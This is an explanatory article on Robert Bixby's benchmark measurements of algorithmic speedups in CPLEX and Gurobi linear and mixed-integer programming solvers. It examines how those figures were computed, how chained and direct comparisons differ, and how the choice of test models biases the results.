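# Robert Bixby's solver speedup measurements as evidence of algorithmic progress

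## How solver speedups are measured, and Bixby's linear programming figures

Robert Bixby is a mathematician who helped write and sell two commercial optimization programs, CPLEX and Gurobi. He ran old and new versions of CPLEX on the same machines to find out how much of their progress came from better algorithms and how much from faster computers. For linear programming, he found that the software alone became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004. For mixed-integer programming, a harder class of problem, he later reported a 29,530-fold speedup between 1991 and 2007. Science advisers to the US government, and later AI forecasters, cited such figures as evidence that algorithms can improve as fast as hardware.

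### Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and solvers

A linear program (LP) is the problem of making some linear quantity, such as total cost, as small or as large as possible while respecting linear constraints. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, writes the general form as: minimize cᵀx subject to Ax = b and l ≤ x ≤ u. Here x is the list of unknowns, c holds their costs, A and b describe the constraints, and l and u are lower and upper limits. A toy example, which Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, uses to present the economist George Stigler's diet problem of 1945, has two foods and two nutrients. Let x₁ be the amount of potatoes and x₂ the amount of beans, each costing 1 per unit:

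- minimize x₁ + x₂
- subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 (protein), x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 3 (carbohydrates), and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0

The cheapest diet is one unit of each food, at a cost of 2.

In a mixed-integer program (MIP), some of the variables must also be whole numbers. Suppose both requirements in the diet problem rise to 4 and the shop sells only whole sacks. Without the whole-sack rule, the best purchase is 4/3 sacks of each food, which costs 8/3. Rounding down to one sack of each misses both requirements, and rounding up to two of each costs 4. The best whole-sack purchase is one sack of one food and two of the other, which costs 3, so rounding the LP answer is not a reliable way to solve the MIP.

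A solver is a general-purpose program that takes any problem of this kind and returns an optimal solution. Practitioners call each concrete problem a model, or an instance. For LPs, solvers have three main methods:

- The primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, exploits the fact that the constraints enclose a region with flat sides and corners, and that an LP with an optimum at a corner can be solved by looking at corners alone. It starts at one corner and moves to a better neighbor until no neighbor is better. In the first diet problem the corners are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), so a start at (3, 0) needs one step.
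- The dual simplex method applies the same procedure to a companion problem, the dual, which has the same optimal value.
- Barrier methods, which grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, travel through the interior of the region toward the optimum.

The basic method for MIPs is branch-and-bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the resulting LP. If a variable comes out fractional, as x₁ = 4/3 does above, the solver splits the problem in two, one part with x₁ ≤ 1 and the other with x₁ ≥ 2, and solves each part as an LP. In the example, both parts give whole numbers at a cost of 3, and the search ends. In larger models the splitting continues, and the solver drops any branch whose LP optimum is no better than a whole-number solution it has already found. The solver has to solve an LP for each branch, so a faster LP method also speeds up solving MIPs.

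Bixby came to this subject from theory. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, recounts that he began an LP code for classroom use in 1983, failed to get any funding for research on LP computation, and founded CPLEX Optimization with Janet Lowe in 1988. When Bixby (2002), in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, reviewed the field's progress, he was affiliated with Rice University and ILOG, which by then owned CPLEX. He later co-founded Gurobi, whose solver first appeared in 2009. He was thus measuring products that he had helped to build and had an interest in selling. He also had working copies of the old versions, which an outsider would have struggled to get. Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012), in *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, told their students that software producers run such studies all the time but rarely publish them.

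### Separating algorithms from machines

If a 2004 solver on a 2004 computer is faster than a 1988 solver on a 1988 computer, both the software and the hardware contribute to the speedup. Running both solvers on the same machine measures the algorithmic speedup, which is the old solver's time divided by the new solver's. Running one solver on both machines measures the hardware speedup. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the total speedup.

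Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, describes a 1986 comparison that shows why the same-machine rule matters. Sharda and Somarajan tested several LP codes for the IBM PC against MPSX/370, a leading code for IBM mainframes, on 16 small problems. LINDO, the best of the PC codes, was on average about 166 times slower. The mainframe was roughly 15 times faster than the PC on a standard arithmetic benchmark, which leaves a factor of about 11 for the software. That factor is only as accurate as the hardware estimate, and a general benchmark may be a poor guide to how fast a machine runs a solver. Running both programs on the same computer makes the hardware estimate unnecessary.

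The 166 is a geometric mean, the usual way to average speedups in this field. For n ratios, it is the nth root of their product. If a new version is 100 times faster on one model and no faster on another, the arithmetic mean of 50.5 mostly reflects the first model, while the geometric mean is 10. The geometric mean also weights gains and losses equally, so a tenfold gain on one model and a tenfold loss on another average out to 1.

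Multiplying the software and hardware speedups assumes that old software would have gained as much from the new machine as new software does. This is hard to check on large models, because old software on an old machine, the slowest of the four combinations, may never finish. The combined figures are therefore best read as calculations rather than measurements.

### The 3,300-fold result

Bixby's 2012 article summarizes the LP measurements, which he first made for 1988 to 2002 and then extended to 2004. From 1988 to 2004, the algorithms in CPLEX improved by a factor of 3,300 and machines by a factor of 1,600, for a combined factor of 5,280,000. The article prints the formula for the combined factor as "3300 · 2000", but the 2000 is evidently a misprint, since 3,300 times 1,600 is exactly the printed result, and Bixby's 2022 slides also have 1,600.

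When gains are measured by time saved, the share credited to algorithms depends on the order of the improvements. Suppose a model takes 5,280,000 seconds, about two months, with the old software on the old machine, and one second with the new software on the new machine. If the new machine arrives first, the time drops to 3,300 seconds, and hardware appears to account for 99.9% of the gain. If the new software arrives first, the time drops to 1,600 seconds, and algorithms appear to account for nearly all of it. Logarithms remove this dependence on order because they turn the product of the two speedup factors into a sum. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of speed counts the same, regardless of when it occurs or what causes it.

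| 1988 to 2004 | Speedup | Base-10 logarithm | Share of the gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3,300 | 3.52 | 52% | 16.4 months |
| Machines | 1,600 | 3.20 | 48% | 18.0 months |
| Both | 5,280,000 | 6.72 | 100% | 8.6 months |

The doubling times are 192 months divided by the base-2 logarithm of each speedup, which is 11.7 for algorithms and 10.6 for machines. Bixby called the algorithmic gain "far in excess" of the gain from machines. It was about twice as large, or one extra doubling in sixteen years, so the two gains could also fairly be described as "about equal".

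The 3,300 also depends on which times Bixby compared. For each model he ran the barrier, primal simplex and dual simplex methods and kept only the fastest time. His slides label the comparison "Primal versus best of Primal/Dual/Barrier", so the old end of the scale is the primal simplex method alone. "One can argue whether this is a legitimate approach", he wrote in the 2012 article, adding that it was the one he had used. The objection is that a user does not know in advance which method will be fastest. But a user could start all three side by side and stop when the first one finishes, which would take at most three times the computing work of the fastest method. Dividing 3,300 by three leaves 1,100, which gives a doubling time of 19 months and an algorithmic share of about 49%, so even on this harsh accounting algorithms and machines contributed about equally.

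A barrier method ends close to an optimal point but not at a corner, and a further step called crossover is needed to reach one. Bixby also included crossover in every barrier time, which lengthened the new software's measured times. Commercial solvers treat crossover as part of the method, and branch-and-bound needs a corner solution to restart quickly from one branch to the next.

Several advances that Bixby dates to around 1990 contributed to this speedup. Developers turned the dual simplex method, previously used almost only within branch-and-bound, into a general-purpose LP method. They gave it a "steepest-edge" rule, which chooses each move by how much it improves the objective per unit of distance. They found better ways to factor matrices, which takes up much of the running time of barrier methods, and to divide that work among several processors. They also greatly improved the linear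 algebra in simplex codes for large, sparse models, in which each constraint involves only a few of the variables.

According to Bixby's 2022 slides, CPLEX 1.0 ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer in 1987 without finding a feasible solution to an airline's fleet-assignment model with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. Later, CPLEX 3.0 on a Hewlett-Packard workstation solved the model in 27,765 seconds with the primal simplex method, 2,440 with the dual simplex method using Dantzig's original selection rule, 1,400 with the barrier method, and 273 with the dual simplex method using steepest edge. The best method was about 100 times faster than the primal simplex method on the same machine and in the same version of the program. Gaps like this one could plausibly account for much of the 3,300-fold speedup, which is why the best-of-three rule matters to the result.

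Some speedups are hard to classify as algorithmic or hardware progress. In the early to mid-1990s, CPLEX and the computer maker SGI built a barrier solver that was about 40 times faster than OSL, IBM's rival product. The same slides break this speedup down into a factor of 3 to 4 from newer hardware, 3 to 4 from a better ordering of the matrix, and 4 to 5 from running the code on eight processors. The last gain required both new code and a machine with eight processors, so it could be counted as either kind of progress.

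The pace also varied. Bixby wrote in 2012 that there had been "essentially no improvements in the standard LP algorithms" since 2004. If the 16.4-month doubling time had held for those eight years, it would have produced a further gain of nearly 60-fold. In 2022 he estimated that the pause had ended in about 2015 and that simplex methods had since become roughly three times faster on large models. The doubling time describes sixteen unusually productive years. According to Bixby, the field had believed before then that LP codes were mature and that the simplex method was unlikely to get much better.

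### The production-planning model and the "82 years"

A different speedup figure, measured on a single model, reached the White House. The model was a production-planning LP with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2015) reports that CPLEX 1.0, the 1988 version, took 29.8 days to solve it, in a run that began on 13 November 2002 on a PC with a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 processor. On the same type of processor, CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, took 1.5 hours, and CPLEX 9.0, from 2003, took 59.1 seconds. These are speedups of 480-fold and 43,500-fold over the 1988 version, with no contribution from hardware.

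The slide also identifies the algorithm as Dantzig's primal simplex method. That seems to apply to all three runs, and if so, the whole gain came from better implementation of a method from 1947. "Algorithmic" progress in Bixby's sense includes this kind of engineering as well as new methods.

In a 2010 report on computing research, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed in many areas. Its main numerical example came from Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert at the Zuse Institute Berlin. The council reported that a benchmark production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 with the computers and linear programming algorithms of the day. By 2003 it took roughly one minute, a speedup of about 43 million-fold. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms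 a factor of about 43,000. Grötschel also reported an algorithmic speedup of roughly 30,000-fold for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008.

The passage does not mention Bixby, but the example is almost certainly his, because the kind of model, the years, the one-minute time and the algorithmic factor all match his figures. Grötschel also drew on Bixby's material in the 2012 lecture, where he and Borndörfer reproduce the slide with the 3,300 and 1,600 factors, marked "Courtesy Bob Bixby", and acknowledge that much of the information came from him.

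Nobody can have timed an 82-year run on a 1988 computer, and the council says only that it "would have taken" that long. The figure probably comes from multiplying the measured 29.8 days by a hardware factor of 1,000, which gives 29,800 days, or 81.6 years. That factor is reasonable, since Bixby's 1,600 over sixteen years implies about 1,010 over fifteen at the same rate. So the 43,000 comes from an experiment, while the 82 years and the 43 million probably combine its result with a round estimate of hardware progress.

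The step from this model to "many areas" is weaker. Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, observes that the council based its broad conclusion on data from linear solvers. The model it used also showed a far larger gain than is usual for a linear solver. Bixby's average for nearly the same period was 3,300, about a thirteenth of the model's 43,000. Whether algorithms "vastly" outpaced machines therefore depends on the choice of model. Algorithms beat machines by a factor of two with the average and 43 with the production-planning model. On the logarithmic scale, the algorithmic share rises from 52% to 61%.

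The contrast is sharper over the last few years of the period. Between the 1997 and 2003 versions, the production-planning model became about 90 times faster to solve. Across 677 LPs, Bixby's geometric mean speedup from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3, although it was over 20 for models with more than 500,000 constraints. The second period is two years shorter, but two more years would hardly close a gap that wide. Another single model, a next-day planning LP in a talk by Bixby (2009), had almost all of its speedup by 1994. It took more than 40 hours with CPLEX 1.0, 18 minutes with the 1994 version and 12 minutes with the 2004 version, a speedup of only 1.5 times over the last ten years.

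Much of this variation comes from size, because the old methods wasted more work on larger models and so left more room for improvement. The pattern is clear in a family of military airlift models that differ mainly in size. From CPLEX 1.0 to CPLEX 8.0, released in 2002, the speedup was 4-fold on the smallest model, with 2,953 constraints, about 250-fold on one with 33,874, and 1,695-fold on the largest, with 114,944.

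The production-planning run shows that, on one ordinary PC, fifteen years of software development cut the computing time from a month to a minute. That is strong evidence of what better code can do for a very large LP, but much weaker evidence of the benefit to someone with the problems of 1988. The largest LPs in the 1986 comparison of PC codes had about 1,000 constraints. On the smallest airlift model, which was nearly three times that size, fourteen years of better algorithms cut the solving time from 0.4 seconds to 0.1.

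## Bixby's mixed-integer programming figures, 1991 to 2017

Bixby's 29,530-fold speedup for mixed-integer programming comes from a much larger experiment than the production-planning run. In late 2007 he ran twelve versions of CPLEX, spanning sixteen years, on nearly 1,900 models from universities and companies. He calculated the speedup from each version to the next and multiplied the eleven results together. Comparing the first version directly with the last gives a far lower figure.

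### The 2007 test

Bixby describes the procedure in his 2012 article, and his later slides add the settings he used:

1. He recompiled twelve versions, from CPLEX 1.2 (the first that could solve MIPs) to CPLEX 11, for a bank of identical machines.
2. He ran every version on every model with default settings and stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours.
3. For each pair of consecutive versions, he kept the models that at least one of the two had solved to optimality. He divided the older version's time by the newer one's, using 30,000 seconds for a run that had failed.
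4. He took the geometric mean of these ratios, which gave one speedup per pair.
5. He multiplied the eleven speedups to get 29,530.

The test would have taken about 21 years on a single machine if every run had reached the limit. The old versions were recompiled with modern compilers, so the result excludes gains from better compilers. Most users rely on default settings, but these may favor the newer versions. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that vendors may now tune their defaults better, in which case an old solver would gain more from manual tuning.

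The models came from a library of 2,791 that Bixby and others had built up over almost twenty years. According to his 2017 slides, Bixby removed 559 "easy" models, 348 "duplicates" and 22 whose LPs alone were too hard. That should leave 1,862, but the slides give 1,852 and the 2012 article gives 1,892. The right number is probably 1,852, which also appears in *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010), a paper Bixby co-wrote about a public library of test models. A difference of 40 models would hardly change the average speedup. Removing the easy models, a fifth of the library, matters more. It raises the average because there is little room for a speedup when both versions of a solver solve a model almost instantly.

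### The two large jumps

A 29,530-fold speedup in sixteen years means a doubling about every 13 months, compared with 16.4 months for the LP result. The gains were uneven. CPLEX 3.0 (1994) was nearly 5.5 times faster than version 2.1, and CPLEX 6.5 (1998) was more than 10 times faster than version 6.0. These two steps account for about 39% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the other nine averaged about twofold each.

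Bixby attributes the 1994 jump to the maturing of the dual simplex method. When branch-and-bound splits a problem, each new LP differs from the previous one only in the limit on one variable. The dual simplex method can continue from the old optimum even though it violates the new limit, while the primal simplex method cannot do so directly. According to Koch and colleagues, solving the changed LP often takes fewer than ten steps, while the first LP takes thousands.

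Bixby writes that before the late 1990s, commercial MIP codes got faster only because machines and LP algorithms did. Part of the MIP speedup is therefore also LP progress, so the 29,530-fold MIP result and the 3,300-fold LP result should not count as two independent cases of algorithmic progress.

The 1998 jump came instead from decades of research on cutting planes, which are extra constraints that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional solutions do not. In the whole-sack diet problem, summing the constraints 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 and dividing by 3 gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 8/3, so in whole sacks x₁ + x₂ must be at least 3. With that constraint added, the cheapest corners of the LP are (1, 2) and (2, 1). Both are whole-number solutions, so the solver does not need to branch.

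Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson used cutting planes in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 42 cities. In 1983 and 1987, two research teams modified commercial solvers to use cutting planes and better preprocessing, and solved real-world models that had appeared intractable. But vendors kept the basic MIP methods of the 1970s. With version 6.5, the CPLEX developers tried to add as many of the unused ideas as they could. The tenfold jump therefore reflects when CPLEX adopted some thirty years of research, most of it much older than 1998. A forecaster who reads Bixby's chart as a record of when people had new ideas would misdate much of the progress.

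Bixby (2012), in *1000X MIP Tricks*, a talk from June of that year, gave a speedup for each main component of CPLEX 6.5:

| Component | What it does | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting planes | Add constraints that exclude fractional solutions | 33.3 |
| Presolve | Simplifies the model before the search | 7.7 |
| Variable selection | Chooses which variable to branch on | 2.7 |
| Node presolve | Tightens the limits on variables at each branch | 1.3 |
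| Heuristics | Look for good whole-number solutions early | 1.1 |
| Dive probing | Tries out values of variables while following a branch down | 1.1 |

These figures come from 78 models that earlier versions could not solve and that version 6.5 solved in under 1,000 seconds. Bixby selected the models on which the new version did best, which explains how one component can show a 33-fold gain when the whole release gained about tenfold on the full test set. Multiplying the component figures together would also be a mistake because, as Koch and colleagues explain in their 2022 study, some components make others more effective, and when one is switched off, the rest often make up for part of the loss.

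Bixby's slides include the example of a company scheduling its production, stock and truck deliveries. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, examined 489,870 search branches and took 3,466 seconds to solve the problem. CPLEX 11.0 added 215 cutting planes, examined 12 branches and took 0.63 seconds. Bixby does not name the machines, so hardware may account for some of the difference in time, but a faster processor would not reduce the number of branches.

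That model was a workaround for an original version that had produced no good solutions. The analysts had fixed the production decisions first, imitating the company's human schedulers, and left the rest to the solver. The original model later became solvable in about 100 seconds, and its solution was 20% better, a benefit that a speedup ratio for the simplified model does not measure.

### Chained and direct speedups

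If every version had solved every model, multiplying the speedups between consecutive versions would give exactly the same result as comparing the first version with the last, because the times of the versions in between would cancel out. Time limits break this equality. Suppose three versions, A, B and C, run on two models with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| | A | B | C | A to B | B to C | A to C |
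|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 s | 10 s | 1 s | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Model 2 | unsolved | unsolved | 10 s | left out | 100 | 100 |
| Geometric mean | | | | 10 | 31.6 | 100 |

The chained speedup is 10 times 31.6, or 316. The direct speedup is 100. The difference comes from model 2, which drops out of the comparison between A and B because neither solved it. Chaining is equivalent to assuming that B was ten times faster than A on model 2, as it was on model 1. If B would have needed 1,000 seconds on model 2 and A 10,000, 316 is right. If both would have needed just over 1,000 seconds, 100 is about right. If A would have needed a million seconds, both figures are too low.

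Andrea Lodi, an optimization researcher then at the University of Bologna, directly compared CPLEX versions 1.2 and 11.0. Koch and colleagues report that version 11.0 was on average 67.9 times faster on his 1,734 models. Bixby's figure for the same two versions is 435 times as large as Lodi's.

The time limit lowered Lodi's figure. Within 30,000 seconds, version 1.2 solved only 15.0% of the 1,852 models and version 11.0 solved 67.1%. Roughly half of the models were therefore solved by version 11.0 but not by version 1.2, and for these the ratio uses 30,000 seconds in place of the old version's unknown time. If version 11.0 solves such a model in 300 seconds, the model adds a speedup of 100 to the average, however long version 1.2 would have needed. To show the full 29,530-fold speedup within the limit, a model would have to take version 11.0 about one second and version 1.2 almost the full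 30,000. A direct test with this limit could therefore hardly have produced Bixby's number, whatever the true speedup was.

Models that neither version solved probably lowered Lodi's average too. Version 11.0 solved about 1,243 of the 1,852 models. If Lodi's 1,734 came from the same collection, version 11.0 failed to solve at least 490 of them, and version 1.2 would have failed on nearly all of those. Each model that neither solved would have entered the average as a ratio of 1. Leaving such ties out, as Bixby did, would raise the direct figure to roughly 360, which is still only about one-eightieth of 29,530.

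The remaining gap depends on how the old versions would have done on models they never finished. The chained figure extrapolates to these models from a set that changes at every step. The early comparisons cover only models that the solvers of the early 1990s could handle, while the later ones include much harder models. Bixby acknowledged this in his 2012 article by calling the improvement "projected", but his slides label the same number an improvement without that qualifier.

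Some evidence suggests that the extrapolation is not too generous. In an earlier study, which Koch and colleagues also summarize, Bixby and his co-workers compared CPLEX 5.0 with CPLEX 8.0 on 758 models. The average speedup was about 12, but it was 528 for models that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. If hard models usually gain more, early gains on easier models may understate how much the same improvements helped on hard ones. But choosing models because the old version was slow on them also favors the new version, since some of them will have been slow only because they suited the old version badly. The true average without a time limit could be above or below 29,530. Lodi's 67.9 is better read as a lower bound than as a competing estimate.

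### From CPLEX to Gurobi

Bixby later extended the chain with Gurobi. Public benchmarks in 2009 indicated that Gurobi 1.0 was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0, so he multiplied the 29,530 by the later gains of Gurobi. He gave those gains in his 2012 talk and again in slides from Bixby's 2015 lecture and the 2017 one, and the figures do not agree:

| Gurobi versions | 2012 talk | 2015 slides | 2017 slides |
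|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4.0 to 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| **1.0 to 5.0** | **16.2** | **12.8** | **9.3** |
| 5.0 to 6.0 | | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | | | 2.5 |

Bixby's results for the same five versions differ by a factor of 1.7, and most of that difference comes from the step between versions 2.0 and 3.0. He does not explain the differences. The old releases had presumably not changed, so the most likely cause is a change in the test's models, machines or time limit. By 2015 Gurobi's library had grown to 3,550 models.

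Bixby calculated the algorithmic speedup from 1991 to 2012 by multiplying 29,530 by 16.2, and rounded the result to 475,000. He compared this to investing a dollar at 92% annual interest for twenty years. Machines became about 2,000 times faster over the same period, so the combined speedup was roughly a billion. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 63% of that gain, compared with 52% in the LP result.

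This lead over hardware depends on the chained figure. At a constant rate, a 2,000-fold hardware speedup over twenty years comes to about 440-fold over the sixteen years to 2007, far below Bixby's 29,530 for the same years but well above Lodi's 67.9. Because Lodi's figure is a lower bound, the direct comparison does not show whether hardware or algorithms improved more.

Other developers reported similar totals. In their 2010 paper, Koch and colleagues reported a 55,000-fold speedup from CPLEX 1.2 to 12.2, or about 100 million-fold with faster machines included. Their figure comes from an internal test set of 1,852 models, evidently the one Bixby had used, so it is more an extension of his result than a check on it. They warned that practitioners often experiment with models they can already solve, and that developers tend to tune solvers to such models.

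By 2017 Gurobi had reached version 7.0, which Bixby put at 43.2 times the speed of version 1.0. He gave the total algorithmic speedup since 1991 as over 1.3 million, although multiplying the earlier 29,530-fold speedup by 43.2 gives slightly less, 1.28 million. Bixby told his audience that 2017 software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 machine, a figure he had put at 400 two years earlier.

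The figure of 300 is the algorithmic speedup divided by the hardware speedup, which implies that machines had become about 4,300 times faster. The comparison is a thought experiment, because a current solver relies on memory and processor instructions that a 1991 computer lacks. Koch and colleagues note that such solvers will not run on old hardware.

### Very large gains on a few models

Bixby's 2012 talk was mainly about special cases that a solver can be made to detect. One example is b_ball, a model from a first version of the MIPLIB 2010 library. Its 88 yes-or-no variables can be arranged in a grid of 11 rows and 8 columns. Each column must contain exactly five ones, and the goal is to make half of the smallest row total as large as possible. The grid holds 40 ones, so the average row total is 40/11, or about 3.64, and the LP gives half of that, 1.82, as the upper limit. But row totals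 are whole numbers, so the smallest can be at most 3, and the true limit is 1.5.

A solver that does not detect that the objective changes in steps of 0.5 can find a solution worth 1.5 and then search through a vast number of arrangements for one worth between 1.5 and 1.82. Once Gurobi could detect these steps, the solving time fell from over 10,000 seconds to 0.01 seconds.

Another trick removes duplicated work. Branching should split a problem into parts that share no solutions, but sometimes the parts overlap. Suppose a yes-or-no variable b determines which of two whole-number quantities, x or y, may be above zero. The solution in which both are zero is then allowed whether b is 0 or 1, and the solver may examine it twice. Requiring x to be at least 1 in the branch where it may be above zero removes the overlap. On the model neos859080, this change also cut the time from over 10,000 seconds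 to 0.01 seconds.

A model is sometimes faster to solve without branch-and-bound. For one model with a single constraint and 100 yes-or-no variables, Gurobi 4.6 switched to dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller subproblems and needs about eight million simple steps here. It finished in 0.06 seconds, while the rival solver Xpress took 1,961 seconds. CPLEX 12.3 took 671 seconds and its successor, version 12.4, took 2.36, a 284-fold speedup on this one model.

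Most models gain little from such tricks. The overlap problem occurred in 35 of the 510 models in Gurobi's test set, and the median improvement among those 35 was about 1%. Bixby remarked that the extreme cases make it "tough to quote mean improvements over a small set". If the solve time for one of the 35 models falls from 10,000 seconds to 0.01 seconds, a million-fold speedup, and the others do not change, the geometric mean speedup for the group rises by 48%. Across all 510 models, the same gain raises it by less than 3%.

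## Independent re-measurement and the effect of benchmark selection

The closest thing to an outside check on Bixby's figures is the 2022 study by Koch and colleagues, which compares solvers from about 2001 with solvers from about 2020. Three of its four authors worked at the Zuse Institute or the Technical University in Berlin. The fourth, Timo Berthold, worked for FICO, which sells the Xpress solver. The study pools several companies' solvers without ranking them, so its design did not favor FICO over its rivals, although every vendor benefits from a large estimate of progress.

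The study covers only a few years of the periods Bixby measured, so it cannot confirm or refute his speedup factors of 3,300 and 29,530. It tests whether solvers kept improving at that pace, and it treats unsolved models more cautiously than he did.

### Old and new solvers on one machine

For each model, the team compared the fastest result from any old solver with the fastest from any new one. The old solvers were CPLEX 7.0 and Xpress 14.10, plus MOSEK 3.2 for LPs. The new ones were CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, plus MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 for LPs. Researchers call such a combination a virtual best solver, because it represents the speed a user would get by always picking the fastest solver for each model. This assumption matters because in tests for the MIPLIB 2010 library, the three main commercial solvers were about equally fast on average, but on a single model the fastest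 could be 1,000 times as fast as the slowest.

To measure the hardware speedup, the team ran unchanged code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. The barrier method of CPLEX 7 ran 21 times faster on the i7, averaged over 33 LPs, with a range from 16 to nearly 47. A second test used CPLEX's network-flow simplex code, which had apparently not changed between CPLEX 7 and 12, since both versions took the same number of steps. It ran about 20 times faster on the i7, but only about 10 times faster when other work kept the rest of the chip busy.

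For the algorithmic speedup, every solver ran on the new chip with default settings. The old and new solvers both solved 56 of the 60 LPs and 105 of the 339 MIPs within 24 hours. On those models, the new solvers were on average about 9 times faster for LPs and 50 times faster for MIPs. These averages are shifted geometric means, which add a constant to each value before averaging to keep very small values from dominating.

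| About 2001 to 2020 | Speedup | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 16% | 4.6 years |
| LP algorithms | 9 | 12% | 6.3 years |
| MIP algorithms | 50 | 22% | 3.5 years |

Multiplied by the hardware factor, these figures give total speedups of about 180 for LPs and 1,000 for MIPs. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 42% of the LP gain and 57% of the MIP gain. These shares are not far from Bixby's, but algorithms improved much more slowly than in his measurements, where the LP speedup doubled every 16.4 months and the MIP speedup about every 13. Hardware improvement also slowed, from a doubling every 18 months to one every four and a half years, so the shares changed little.

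The table also counts any speedup from extra processor cores as algorithmic, even though it depends on hardware. The new solvers could use eight cores, while the old MIP solvers could use only one, and the hardware tests ran single-core code. If eight cores made the new MIP solvers twice as fast on average, counting that factor as hardware would cut the algorithmic speedup to 25 and its share to about 47%.

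The LP result fits Bixby's account of a long pause. If his doubling time had held over these twenty years, LP algorithms would have become about 25,000 times faster. Koch and colleagues add that individual methods within a given solver often did not speed up at all. The gain came because the fastest method available in 2020 was faster than the fastest available in 2001.

### Models that no old solver could solve

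The 50-fold average leaves out the largest change, which was on models the old solvers could not solve. MIPLIB 2017, the current edition of the field's public library of MIPs, has a benchmark set of 240 models, including 149 that none of the old solvers could solve within a day, even on the modern chip. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those 149 models, solved 123 of them within ten minutes, and needed more than an hour for only two.

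Faster machines would not have closed this gap. Only 14 of the MIPs in the study took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so giving them twelve times as long, roughly equivalent to using a machine twelve times faster, let them solve few additional models. Better algorithms often help by shrinking the search. On the model neos1171737, the old solvers examined 28,354 branches and took 32 hours on the Pentium III, while the new ones needed no branching and took 2.67 seconds on the i7. On another model, mas76, the search shrank by little more than half, and the combined gain from hardware and software was only 57-fold.

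Koch and colleagues advise against dividing a day by 104 seconds and reporting an 830-fold speedup for the 149 models, because the result depends on the time limit the testers chose. They apply several scoring rules to the MIPLIB 2017 set to show how much the choice of rule can change the answer. An unsolved model counts as the time limit under PAR1, ten times the limit under PAR10, and a hundred times the limit under PAR100.

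| Time limit | PAR1 | PAR10 | PAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The highest figure is 220 times the lowest, although the solvers are the same throughout. This inflation arises because multiplying the times of a fraction f of the models by X multiplies the geometric mean of all the times by X to the power f. If the new solvers solve nearly everything, f is roughly the share of models on which the old solvers failed. The 24-hour results fit an f of about 0.69, somewhat above the 62% that 149 models represent, perhaps because the scores leave out some easy models. At that value, PAR10 multiplies the speedup by about 5 and PAR100 by about 24.

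The 335 can reasonably be read as a lower bound, since the old solvers would have needed at least a day for each model they failed on. The PAR10 and PAR100 figures can't be read this way because they assume that every unsolved model would have taken 10 or 100 days, which nobody has tested.

### How the choice of models biases the result

Removing easy models, as Bixby did, raises the measured speedup. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of CPLEX 8.0 (2002) with CPLEX 12.5 (2012) on 2,928 MIPs. The average speedup was 4.71 on the whole set but 78.6 on models that had been hard for the older version.

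Removing models that no solver can finish also raises the measured speedup, since they would otherwise count as ties. The 2022 study left out 12 MIPs that the new solvers could not finish in six hours, too few to matter much. But its 50-fold figure also leaves out every model that only the new solvers could finish, which lowers it. According to the study, its averages therefore considerably understate algorithmic progress.

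Libraries also tend to collect models that gave somebody trouble, since few people submit one that a solver handled at the first attempt. This favors newer solvers, which have more room to improve on such models. The 2010 paper by Koch and colleagues describes how the MIPLIB 2010 team narrowed about 2,000 candidates down to a benchmark set of 87. They removed near-duplicates and any model that either of two free solvers, SCIP and CBC, could solve within a minute. They also required that at least one solver could finish each benchmark model within 24 hours. Nearly every model in the final set could be solved by at least one solver within an hour, but few could be solved by any solver in less than a minute. That range is useful for comparing the solvers of 2010, but as a sample for measuring progress since 2001, the set leans toward models that had only recently become solvable.

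The MIPLIB 2010 team warns that practitioners often work with models they can already solve. A company that needs a schedule by morning will simplify its model until the solver can solve it, and the original version never reaches a library. Solvers therefore look more capable on collected models than they would on all the problems people want to solve. The effect on a speedup figure depends on when users wrote the models. Models from 2001 understate later progress because they were suited to the solvers of that time. Those from 2017 include formulations that nobody would have attempted in 2001, which makes the old solvers look worse.

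Finally, developers tune their programs to public test sets, which inflates the results of newer solvers. The 2022 study used MIPLIB 2010 and 2017, and it reports that developers had tuned considerably to both. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, call this overfitting "the elephant in the room" and describe how developers brought an old version of CPLEX to top performance by adjusting only its settings against public benchmarks. One of the survey's authors works for Alibaba, which makes the solver MindOpt and a tool for this kind of tuning.

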